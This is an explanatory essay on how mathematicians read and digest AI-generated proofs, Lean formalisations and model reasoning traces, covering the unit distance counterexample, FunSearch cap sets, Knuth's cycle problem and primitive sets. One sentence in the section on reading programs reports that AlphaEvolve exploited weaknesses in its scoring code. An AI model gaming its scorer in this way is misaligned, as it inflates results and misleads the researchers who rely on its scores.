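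On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three new results, from most to least "digested", in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A digested proof is one that people have reworked until they can explain its ideas and reuse them.

The most digested proof was by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance. It showed that a solution of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up, or cease to be smooth, in finite time. Tao described the paper as human-readable. The next most digested was Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Tao called this paper "technically human-readable" and said the general strategy was clear: find an approximate solution numerically, then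 prove that an exact one lies close to it. The paper still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, was the least digested.

All three results came with Lean code, so the differences in Tao's list have little to do with how far a machine can check each result. Prior expectations seem to matter more. Experts had already considered the Navier–Stokes strategy a likely route, so they could recognise it even in a rough paper. Nobody had a comparable plan for the Riemann hypothesis. Tao added that in this case at least a human author could help people digest the result, which implies that the code alone would be harder to digest.

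A related result shows how much experts can recover from a proof close to their own work. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of ζ has real part below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced an AI proof of it on 6 October 2026. Within two weeks number theorists had begun to unpack the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts. This is strong evidence of an overlooked pattern, which experts identified by working through the proof. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł were unusually well placed to read it because they had pioneered some of its techniques.

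Interest in the full Riemann proof is also high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Many AI results come with a paper for people to read and Lean code for a machine to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code does not necessarily certify the paper.

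Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, so the code compiled even though the argument it was supposed to verify was wrong.

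The usual procedure for formalising a proof makes it likely that the code will depart from the written argument. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but the procedure doesn't test whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument has a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI released in September 2026, which is separate from the one on Tao's list. One lemma concerns the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is a given smooth function F on a torus. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of this solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires the first m + 5.

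The difference comes from how the two proofs make an infinite sum converge. Both write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and solve for each wave separately. This step can multiply a wave's coefficient by about 1 + |k|. The paper uses four extra derivatives of F to reduce the coefficients by a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁴, which leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, so it needs one more derivative.

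In a second example, the paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure by citing a theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof splits the expression differently and uses a more elementary property of the same operators instead of that theorem. It ends with a different bound that includes an extra term.

Neither example shows an error in OpenAI's paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether its proof is correct. The weaker lemma was evidently enough for the final theorem, since the whole Lean proof compiles. People who formalise proofs by hand also change arguments when a different one is easier. But a mathematician who learns a technique from the paper, or quotes the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in later work, can't rely on the Lean code to support it. The same is true of Rubinstein's guide and any other prose account of the Riemann proof.

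Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to a method that would work for every text, and comparing one lemma with one Lean theorem is far easier. In their two examples, GPT-6 Astra identified the mismatch in about three minutes, though checking it by hand was slow.

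### Reading programs

Programs written by language models gave people mathematical ideas well before models could prove research-level theorems. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a system called FunSearch. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, where lines wrap around so that 0 follows 2. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. In the card game Set, each card is a point with n = 4, and the largest cap set has 20 cards.

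FunSearch prompted the model to write a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than to produce a cap set directly. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The function's score was the size of the resulting set, and high-scoring functions went back into the prompt as examples for the model to improve on. For n = 8, this produced a cap set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

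The researchers then read the programs, one of which built an admissible set, an object from which mathematicians construct large cap sets in high dimensions. They noticed that the set's 12 coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any group, so that (a, b, c) became (b, c, a), left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with symmetries of this kind. With far fewer possibilities to explore, FunSearch found larger admissible sets, which raised the best known lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

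This is probably the clearest example of people getting an idea from an output alone. It helped that the program was short and gave a rule rather than just a list of points, and that the researchers could test their idea by running another search.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. Sometimes they asked for a program that searches for one good example, but such a program may reveal little about why the example works. At other times they asked for a program that works for every size of the problem, which is more likely to contain a pattern that people can read and prove. They found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting weaknesses in the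 scoring code, so high scores still needed checking.

### Is an unreadable proof enough?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think that proofs like Alpöge's fall short of what mathematicians want. They argue that a proof was historically something people could understand and share. It let mathematicians check a theorem, at least in principle, without taking anyone's word for it. Formal proofs came to look like an ideal version of this, but the large number of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

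De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger about understanding, as Buzzard's verdict on the Riemann proof suggests, than about justification. Nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the Riemann hypothesis, since anyone with a large enough computer can run a checker on the proof. That means trusting software, but readers of a long human proof also trust colleagues for the parts outside their own field, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

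The reply is that mathematicians can establish the truth first and extract the ideas later. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about digesting proofs, so that a result is eventually "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The record so far partly supports this reply. Experts found the ideas behind the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, and the Riemann code shrank by more than 99% in five days. But Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses show that a lot of work remains even with a shorter proof and a good outline.

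People may not do that work for less famous theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem at the bottom of a conference slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He says nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed the result. AI companies may claim hundreds of theorems at once, with the same effect. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would attract readers anyway, but an obscure result with a long machine-written proof might go unexplained for years.

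Even a proof that people can read may not satisfy them. Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?* describes a talk by the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava about First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public. Srivastava accepted the AI proof of the problem he had contributed, but was "repulsed" by it. Each step was valid and reasonable, yet he kept wanting to ask why anyone would take it. His own proof made one big jump, after which everything seemed to follow naturally.

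Srivastava contrasted this with an AI proof of one of Erdős's problems. There were two obvious ways to begin. Mathematicians had preferred the more elegant one, which allowed some clever tricks early on, but the successful proof used the other. Experts could recognise this human bias from the finished proof because they already knew which route people favoured, but they could not tell whether the model had considered the elegant route and rejected it or had never considered it.

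## The unit distance conjecture: what mathematicians found in the model's trace

OpenAI published a model's proof settling Erdős's unit distance conjecture, along with a version of the model's reasoning trace, and nine mathematicians wrote about both. The proof takes an approach that people had neglected. A finished proof doesn't show whether the model considered the usual approach first, but in this case readers can partly find out from the trace and what the mathematicians wrote. No other case of mathematicians reading a model's reasoning is as well documented.

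### Erdős's problem and the grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. With five points, the maximum is seven of the ten pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The exact maximum quickly becomes too hard to find as n grows, so mathematicians study how fast it increases. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

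Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid, such as √65, and then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point has neighbours at distance √65 in the directions (1, 8) and (4, 7), and in every direction you get from these by swapping the coordinates or changing signs. In a large grid, most points therefore have 16 such neighbours. Counting 16 for each of the n points counts every pair twice, so the shrunken grid has nearly 8n unit distances.

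The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Primes like these factor further in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Here 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of squares. With t different primes of this kind, there are two choices of factor for each prime and so 2ᵗ combinations. Each combination can be multiplied by 1, i, −1 or −i, which brings the number of directions to 4 × 2ᵗ. Including 17 gives 1,105, which has 32 directions.

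The grid must be wider than the distance, and each extra prime lengthens that distance by a larger factor than the last. A grid of n points can therefore use only roughly log n / log log n primes, which leads to about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards 0, so the exponent tends to 1.

Erdős conjectured that the exponent tends to 1 for every arrangement of points. The best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is far too weak to rule out a counterexample. But mathematicians had reasons to believe him. OpenAI notes in its announcement that Matoušek, and later Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, had proved the corresponding statement for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

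### The counterexample

Erdős fixed the number system and used more and more primes. The OpenAI model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems.

A number field is formed by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions, and its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, in which 5 splits into one pair of factors. The model used fields of degree 2f in which each chosen prime splits into f pairs. Each prime then gives f two-way choices instead of one, and t primes give 2^(tf) combinations.

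Unique factorisation can fail in these fields, so the model had to use ideals, which are substitutes for numbers, as the factors. A combination of ideals need not correspond to an actual number. But ideals fall into classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. If the field has at most Hᶠ classes, some class contains at least (2ᵗ/H)ᶠ of the combinations. The model kept those and turned each into a number u that serves as a direction.

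The construction also has to limit the size of the point set. Each number in one of these fields has f complex values, which work like coordinates, and the model kept only points whose coordinates are all within a fixed bound. There are at most e^(Bf) of these, where B depends on the chosen primes but not on f. Every direction u has absolute value 1 in all f coordinates, so adding u to a point moves each coordinate by only 1, and the result is within the bound often enough for the count to work. The model then kept only the first coordinate of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane.

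OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that the n points have at least ½n·e^(γf/2) unit distances, where γ = t log 2 − log H is positive when 2ᵗ is larger than H. Since n is at most e^(Bf), f is at least (log n)/B, so the number of unit distances is at least ½n^(1 + γ/2B). The extra term γ/2B doesn't shrink as n grows, which disproves the conjecture. Each extra choice in this construction multiplies the number of points by the same factor, rather than by a growing factor as in Erdős's grid.

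The argument still needs fields of arbitrarily high degree in which H stays fixed and the chosen primes keep splitting. In 1964, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which H stays bounded. Later number theorists, including Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, worked out how to make chosen primes split at every level. Alon and colleagues say the new part of the proof was using fields of growing degree to place points in the plane, rather than the tower itself.

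The original proof shows that the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount but doesn't give its value. Alon and colleagues worked out one example, chosen for simplicity, in which the amount is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014. With Sawin's value, n raised to that power reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10²¹, whereas with the earlier value n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

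The blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raises the gain again, to about 0.0317. Its author, who has no formal training in algebraic number theory, first called the result tentative and later added that, after independent verification, the proof seemed sound. The upper bound proved in 1984 allows a gain of up to 1/3.

### What the mathematicians drew from the trace

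OpenAI gave the model a problem statement, written by another AI system, with instructions to either prove or disprove the conjecture. The instructions set out what each would require and specified that partial progress wouldn't count. The released trace, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is more than 50 pages long.

In the companion paper, the number theorist Arul Shankar discusses the trace in the most detail. He observes that a significant majority of the model's thoughts are attempts to build a counterexample. He takes this as a sign of some mix of good intuition, willingness to try approaches that others consider long shots, and a predisposition towards constructions.

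Many of these attempts are simple. In one, the model takes d vectors of length 1 and marks every point that is a sum of some of them. This gives n = 2ᵈ points and about ½n log₂ n unit distances, fewer than Erdős's grid gives. The model also tries regular polygons, overlapping copies of the grid and configurations from finite arithmetic. Between these attempts, it repeatedly looks for a better upper bound, but the known methods never give one below n^(4/3).

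Alon and colleagues quote a remark from one of those attempts at an upper bound. The model writes that any finite arrangement can be replaced by one whose coordinates are algebraic numbers, which might let number theory limit the number of unit distances. But the degree of those numbers could be enormous, which would make the limit useless. The model then turns this obstacle into an idea for disproving the conjecture. It suggests that the degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields deserve a closer look. The finished proof doesn't show this step, because it starts with the number fields already in place.

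Shankar also identifies a turning point, a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", in which the model supposes that a fixed prime splits completely in fields of high degree. He writes that the model went through ideas quickly until that paragraph, then homed in on the proof methodically.

The model had already considered that possibility about 30 pages earlier in OpenAI's released trace, in the case where the prime 2 splits completely in larger and larger fields. A rough calculation gave on the order of n² unit distances, and the model wrote, "That cannot be right." The objection was correct, since the 1984 theorem rules out anything above n^(4/3). But the theorem leaves open smaller gains, which would still disprove the conjecture. The model later returned to the question, called it a "dangerous thought", decided there must be a flaw somewhere and moved on again.

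Two things are different at the turning point. Just before it, the model observes that in a suitable field, dividing a number by its complex conjugate gives a result with absolute value 1 in every coordinate. That disposes of its main worry, which was that the directions might be huge in coordinates other than the first. It also notes that a larger prime avoids the clash with the theorem. By its rough calculation the gain is log 2 / log p, so p = 5 gives an impossible 0.43, while p = 13 gives 0.27, which no known theorem forbids. (This assumes that every combination of ideals corresponds to a number, and the true gain is far smaller.)

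Later in the trace, the model explains why its final answer picks the number field first and then looks for primes that split in it. The answer itself doesn't include this explanation. The model first tries fixing t small primes and then searching for a field in which they all split. By its estimate, this makes the logarithm of the loss grow like t^(3/2) log t, while the logarithm of the number of choices grows only like t. For t = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 4,600 against 100. Choosing the primes last may make them huge, but this only reduces the size of the gain, and any fixed gain is enough. The model concludes that it may have been "choosing the primes in the wrong order". This explanation would be useful to someone trying to adapt the proof to another problem.

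The model's tower grows by steps whose degrees are powers of 3, although powers of 2 lead to slightly simpler notation. Alon and colleagues looked to the trace for the reason. They call it unclear, but mention a line about "nuisances" that affect 2-towers and disappear for 3-towers.

The trace wasn't necessary here, because OpenAI's paper reproduces the model's final answer verbatim, including the remark that 3 avoids "all dyadic infinite-prime issues". The construction needs fields whose numbers have only real values, until i is added at the end. Steps of 3-power degree preserve this property automatically, while steps of 2-power degree need an extra condition. The file that the mathematicians call the AI proof had already been through rounds of editing, which may have removed the remark.

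Victor Wang writes that the trace probably indicates the model used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, and he asks whether they expected an AI company to get headline results from their work. In the trace OpenAI released, the model refers to constructions of "Hajir–Maire type". Its final answer mentions neither Hajir nor Maire and describes the method as a standard form of the Golod–Shafarevich argument. OpenAI's editors added the credit to the paper.

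Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, explains that when a mathematician doesn't cite related work, colleagues assume they didn't know about it, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of it. A trace is better evidence for assigning credit than the answer alone because it can show that a technique came up in the model's reasoning, though it can't show which paper the model learned the technique from.

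### What came from the proof or from memory

The nine mathematicians based most of their explanations for why people missed the counterexample on the proof and their own experience with the problem, not on the trace.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet:

- spending significant time on the conjecture;
- seriously trying to disprove it, although Erdős often said he believed it;
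- expecting enough from other number fields to spend a long time exploring them;
- knowing enough class field theory, the subject that supplies the towers, to see that existing results could finish the job.

Only the second of these conditions is about believing the conjecture. The others are about attention, confidence in a method and specialist knowledge. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

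Daniel Litt's explanation overlaps with Bloom's. Litt, who had little experience with the problem, suggests that people working on it may have anchored on a poor approach or a mistaken belief about the answer, or that the solution may have needed ideas from a field most of them didn't know. He finds both possibilities uncomfortable, because they would mean that specialisation has made mathematicians miss some good results.

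Timothy Gowers used to think the unit distance conjecture was probably true. It had no obvious counterexample, and it implied another famous Erdős conjecture, about how many different distances n points must determine, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved up to a small factor. Gowers now calls this a story that turned out to be incorrect. A true consequence is only some evidence for a conjecture, because false statements can also have true consequences.

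Gowers's measure of difficulty, the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, makes it possible to separate this belief from the mathematics. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of how far one can compress a piece of information. He gives three hints for this problem:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
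3. Let the degree of the number fields grow, but keep the primes small (in technical terms, use prime ideals whose norm stays bounded).

Will Sawin supplied the third hint and thought it would have helped a lot, though probably not enough to make the rest routine. The first hint counts as more than one bit because experts thought a counterexample unlikely. If they had put the chance at 1 in 32, the hint would count as five bits, since 32 = 2⁵. Gowers guesses that even with this adjustment the full series of hints is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof, though he admits he is "speculating wildly".

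Sawin gives a mathematical reason why the third hint was hard to find. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and use more and more primes in it. But every number field, whatever its degree, has roughly X/log X prime ideals up to a large size X. The choices and their drawbacks therefore balance as they do for the Gaussian integers, which gives Erdős's bound again. A mathematician who tried fields of degree 4, 6 and 8 would see no improvement and have no reason to continue. The gain appears only if the primes stay bounded while the degree grows.

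Jacob Tsimerman had come close. At the suggestion of another mathematician, Boris Alexeev, he looked for a counterexample using a changing family of number fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. The construction could be set up in many ways, with different sizes for the primes and different requirements for how they split. He worked on the problem briefly and made no progress. He was trying to disprove the conjecture, so belief in it can't explain his failure.

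Sawin also simplified the proof after reading it. The model had used many primes, with two options for each pair of factors. For a pair P and P′, Sawin's version allows any product of k factors, each either P or P′. That gives k + 1 options per pair, so a single prime is enough if k is large. The simple example in the companion paper uses only the prime 101.

OpenAI's released trace also contains a version with one prime, along with the question of why it doesn't already work and the suggestion that the number of ideal classes might grow at least as fast as the number of combinations. That is a reasonable worry with two options per pair, but allowing more options removes it. A reader who had followed up this passage might have found the simplification, but Sawin got it from the proof.

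### How far to trust the released trace

The mathematicians based their observations about the trace on the rewritten summary, not the model's original output, and the editing affects some observations more than others. Shankar's estimate that most of the trace seeks a counterexample depends on what the editors cut. If they removed repetitive attempts to prove an upper bound because these led nowhere, the original might have been more evenly divided between the two. His impression that the search became methodical may also be a result of the rewriting, which tends to make an argument more orderly.

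Observations that an idea was present are safer. An editor shortening a text may leave ideas out, but has little reason to invent a passage in which the model considers the right idea and wrongly drops it. The order of the main ideas is probably reliable too, because later passages build on earlier ones. Names are less certain, since an editor or an AI assistant could have added "Hajir–Maire" to clarify a vaguer reference.

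Even the original trace would leave open Gowers's question of how much thinking the model did without writing it down. If each written step took a lot of hidden searching, the model could be far less efficient at finding ideas than the trace suggests.

The trace is also a single example. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and chose to publish this trace because the model succeeded. Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Persisting with an unlikely idea looks like good judgement in a successful run, but it could waste most of the effort in others.

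### Which claims about human bias hold up

The claim that most experts believed the conjecture is well supported by people's accounts, and the trace adds no further evidence. Gowers says he believed it, Bloom documents that Erdős did too, and Scientific American reports that mathematicians had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into disproving it.

It is much harder to show that this belief made them miss the counterexample. MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* says the crucial factor was working on the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and making the effort to apply known approaches. The trace supports the point about effort better than the point about the hypothesis, because the model went back and forth between trying to prove the conjecture and trying to disprove it, and repeatedly assumed that its best idea must have a flaw.

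The trace fits Sawin's explanation better. Shortly before its "dangerous thought", the model does the calculation Sawin describes, finds that the degree of the field cancels out, and concludes that it has only recovered Erdős's bound. In the released version, the model reaches number fields within six pages but takes more than thirty pages after that to commit to fixed primes and growing degree. Most of the visible effort went into the step covered by Gowers's third hint. The released version is a rewritten summary, so page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest the mathematics was a serious obstacle even for a solver willing to look for a counterexample.

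The trace can't show how hard it is to overcome the belief that the conjecture is true, because the prompt already did much to counter that belief. It described a disproof as one of two acceptable outcomes, which came close to giving the model Gowers's first hint. Shankar may still be right that the model was predisposed to attempt constructions, but the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of improving an upper bound that had stood since 1984 could each explain part of what he saw.

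The trace also contains some evidence that human opinion influenced the model. During a long detour through a related construction, the model writes that an unproved inequality, which might block the construction, "would explain why this easy-looking construction is not known to beat Erdős". Here it uses the fact that nobody had succeeded as a reason to expect an obstacle. Its objection to the n² result relied instead on a theorem. A finished proof wouldn't reveal either kind of doubt, but readers can tell them apart in a trace. One remark doesn't show that the model generally defers to human opinion, which is better tested with controlled experiments.

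Wood makes the boldest claim about what people could have done. She believes that if the experts who wrote the companion paper had come together a month earlier and spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they did understanding the model's solution, they would have found one. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. She made this judgement after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns in the same paper that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. His own attempt suggests that finding a counterexample would have been harder than she thinks, though he worked on it only briefly and without the rest of the group.

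Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues later used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit. Once you know that something might be possible, he said, "you're willing to try a bit harder to actually get it to work". Their success is consistent with the idea that low expectations had held people back, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what seemed possible. But the disproof also gave them a new method, so it is impossible to tell how much greater confidence contributed.

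Traces from failed runs would help to separate these explanations. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computing power and published how often they succeeded. These success rates don't show whether the models spent the failed runs trying to prove the conjecture, or looked for a counterexample but gave up on growing degree, as Tsimerman did.

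## Other cases in which mathematicians read a model's working

Mathematicians have read very different kinds of records of how models worked on several other problems. OpenAI let outsiders read raw traces from one of its older models. Claude kept a log of its experiments on a puzzle of Donald Knuth's. For a problem about sets of whole numbers, readers had only ChatGPT's summary of the trace, which leaves out the idea they most wanted to find.

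### Raw traces from an older model

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had 14 mathematicians read 29 raw traces from OpenAI's o3-mini for the study *Beyond benchmark scores*. The traces came from attempts at FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark. Its problems range from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The mathematicians found that the model knew a lot of mathematics but often guessed informally where they would have wanted a proof.

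FrontierMath questions have answers that a program can check, so a correct guess gets full marks. A trace may show that a rule is based on only a few tested cases, as in the earlier example of n² + n + 41.

This finding is now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2025, reviewers in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* described xAI's model as improving at proofs "from a low base" and still inclined to grind through calculations. By October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) was testing models on open Erdős problems and linking to Lean proofs of solutions, in which a guess can't take the place of a proof step.

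### Claude's log of 31 experiments

Looking for patterns in small cases can still be a good way to find a result, as long as someone then proves it. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of a problem this way in early 2026. Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had been working on the problem for several weeks.

The problem concerns m³ points, each labelled with three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows lead from each point to the points reached by adding 1 to i, to j or to k, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once, for every m above 2. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

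Stappers gave Claude the problem and told it to write up each experiment in a file before starting the next. Knuth's account follows this log, which covers 31 experiments run in about an hour.

Claude first restated the problem as choosing, at each point, which tour takes which arrow. There are six ways to do this at each point, so the case m = 3, which has 27 points, has 6²⁷ combinations, or about 10²¹. A brute-force search was too slow, and simple formulas failed. In experiment 15 Claude sorted the points into layers according to s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next, which makes the choices easier to organise. Random searches then found solutions for particular values of m, but after experiment 25 Claude wrote that they could not give a general construction and that it would "need pure math".

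Experiment 27 nearly succeeded. For every m from 3 to 9, it produced three tours that each visited every point, but the tours used some of the same arrows at 3(m − 1) points. For m = 9 that is only 24 points out of 729. Claude couldn't resolve the conflicts, and two experiments later it showed that this approach could not work. It then went back to a solution that a random search had found in experiment 20, and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one digit. In experiment 31 it turned that observation into a rule. The table below gives the rule by showing which digit each tour increases.

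| Layer | Condition | Tour 1 | Tour 2 | Tour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |
| any other s | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| any other s | any other i | j | i | k |

Each row contains i, j and k once, so the three tours never use the same arrow. It is less obvious that each tour visits every point. In the smallest case, m = 3, start the first tour at 022. The digits add up to 4, so s = 1, and since i is not 2, the tour increases j, which goes from 2 back to 0. At 002, s = 2 and i = 0, so the tour increases k and reaches 000. Continuing in this way gives

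022 → 002 → 000 → 001 → 011 → 012 → 010 → 020 → 021 → 121.

The first nine points are those with i = 0. The tour then visits the nine points with i = 1 and the nine with i = 2, and returns to 022 after 27 steps.

Claude had tested the rule for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers tested it for every odd m up to 101. Knuth supplied the proof. The first tour changes i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so it covers one value of i at a time. While i = 0, k goes up by 2 each time the tour returns to the layer s = 0. In the example, the points in that layer are 000, 012 and 021, where k is 0, 2 and 1. If m is odd, steps of 2 eventually reach every value of k. If m were 4, they would reach only 0 and 2, so this argument fails for even m. Knuth used a similar argument to prove that the other two tours are complete, and Kim Morrison of the Lean community soon formalised the proof.

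Knuth also counted the rules similar to Claude's. There are 11,502 tours that visit every point when m = 3, and 996 of them extend to every odd m by a rule of this kind. He combined these in threes and found exactly 760 valid rules that, like Claude's, treat only the values 0 and m − 1 as special. He looked at several and found none nicer than Claude's. Maximilian Reitbauer later found one that is simpler to compute, which is number 369 on Knuth's list.

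The log shows that Claude found a strange-looking rule by studying a solution from a random search, after more elegant ideas had failed. Someone working on even m could use the log to avoid approaches that Claude had ruled out. But Knuth's proof and his count of 760 depend only on the rule.

The log also differs from a trace. Claude wrote it for Stappers, who had to keep reminding Claude to update it, and some results were lost when he restarted the program after errors. One formula in the log contains a misprint, which Knuth could correct because the sequence is a classical one that appears in one of his books.

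Stappers also reported that when he asked Claude to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. Ho Boon Suan then used another model, GPT-5.3-codex, to produce a program that worked for every even m he tested from 8 up. Within days, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that the program always works. Knuth called the proof "apparently flawless".

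### Primitive sets and the wrong turn "at move one"

The trace matters more when a model's answer contains an idea that specialists had missed. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every member n. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to 0 as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best previous bound, with about 1.399 in place of 1.

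In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematics training, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to the thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m, he told the model not to search the internet, asked for a proof or disproof, and warned that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". After 80 minutes the model returned a proof. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao says that people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

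In a chain of divisors such as 12, 4, 2, 1, each number divides the one before. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. So if you choose a chain at random, the probabilities that it passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. The conjecture therefore follows if there is a way of choosing the chain at random so that it passes through each large n with probability very close to 1/(n log n).

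Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues explain in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) that earlier work had implicitly used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor. Starting from 12, it can only go to 4, then 2, then 1. The model's proof uses the function Λ, which also appears in the Riemann proof and equals log p for powers of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The new chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. For n = 12, the possible values of q are 2, 3 and 4, and the corresponding values of Λ(q) are log 2, log 3 and log 2. These add up to log 12, so the chain moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28.

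The set {4, 6} shows the difference. Starting from 12, the old chain always passes through 4 and never through 6, while the new one can reach either. Tao (2026) explains in a blog post that the old chain favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. This bias weakens the bound by a factor of e^γ, or about 1.78, where γ is Euler's constant. Lichtman had reduced this factor to 1.399 with further work. The new chain doesn't have this bias, so it gives the conjectured bound of 1.

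Mathematicians disagreed at first about what the wrong turn had been. In the discussion on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao suggested that people had gone wrong by moving the problem to a continuous setting. Another contributor objected that neither Erdős's original argument nor Lichtman's did this. Tao then suggested instead that earlier arguments followed only a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new ones follow all its prime factors. Lichtman endorsed this description.

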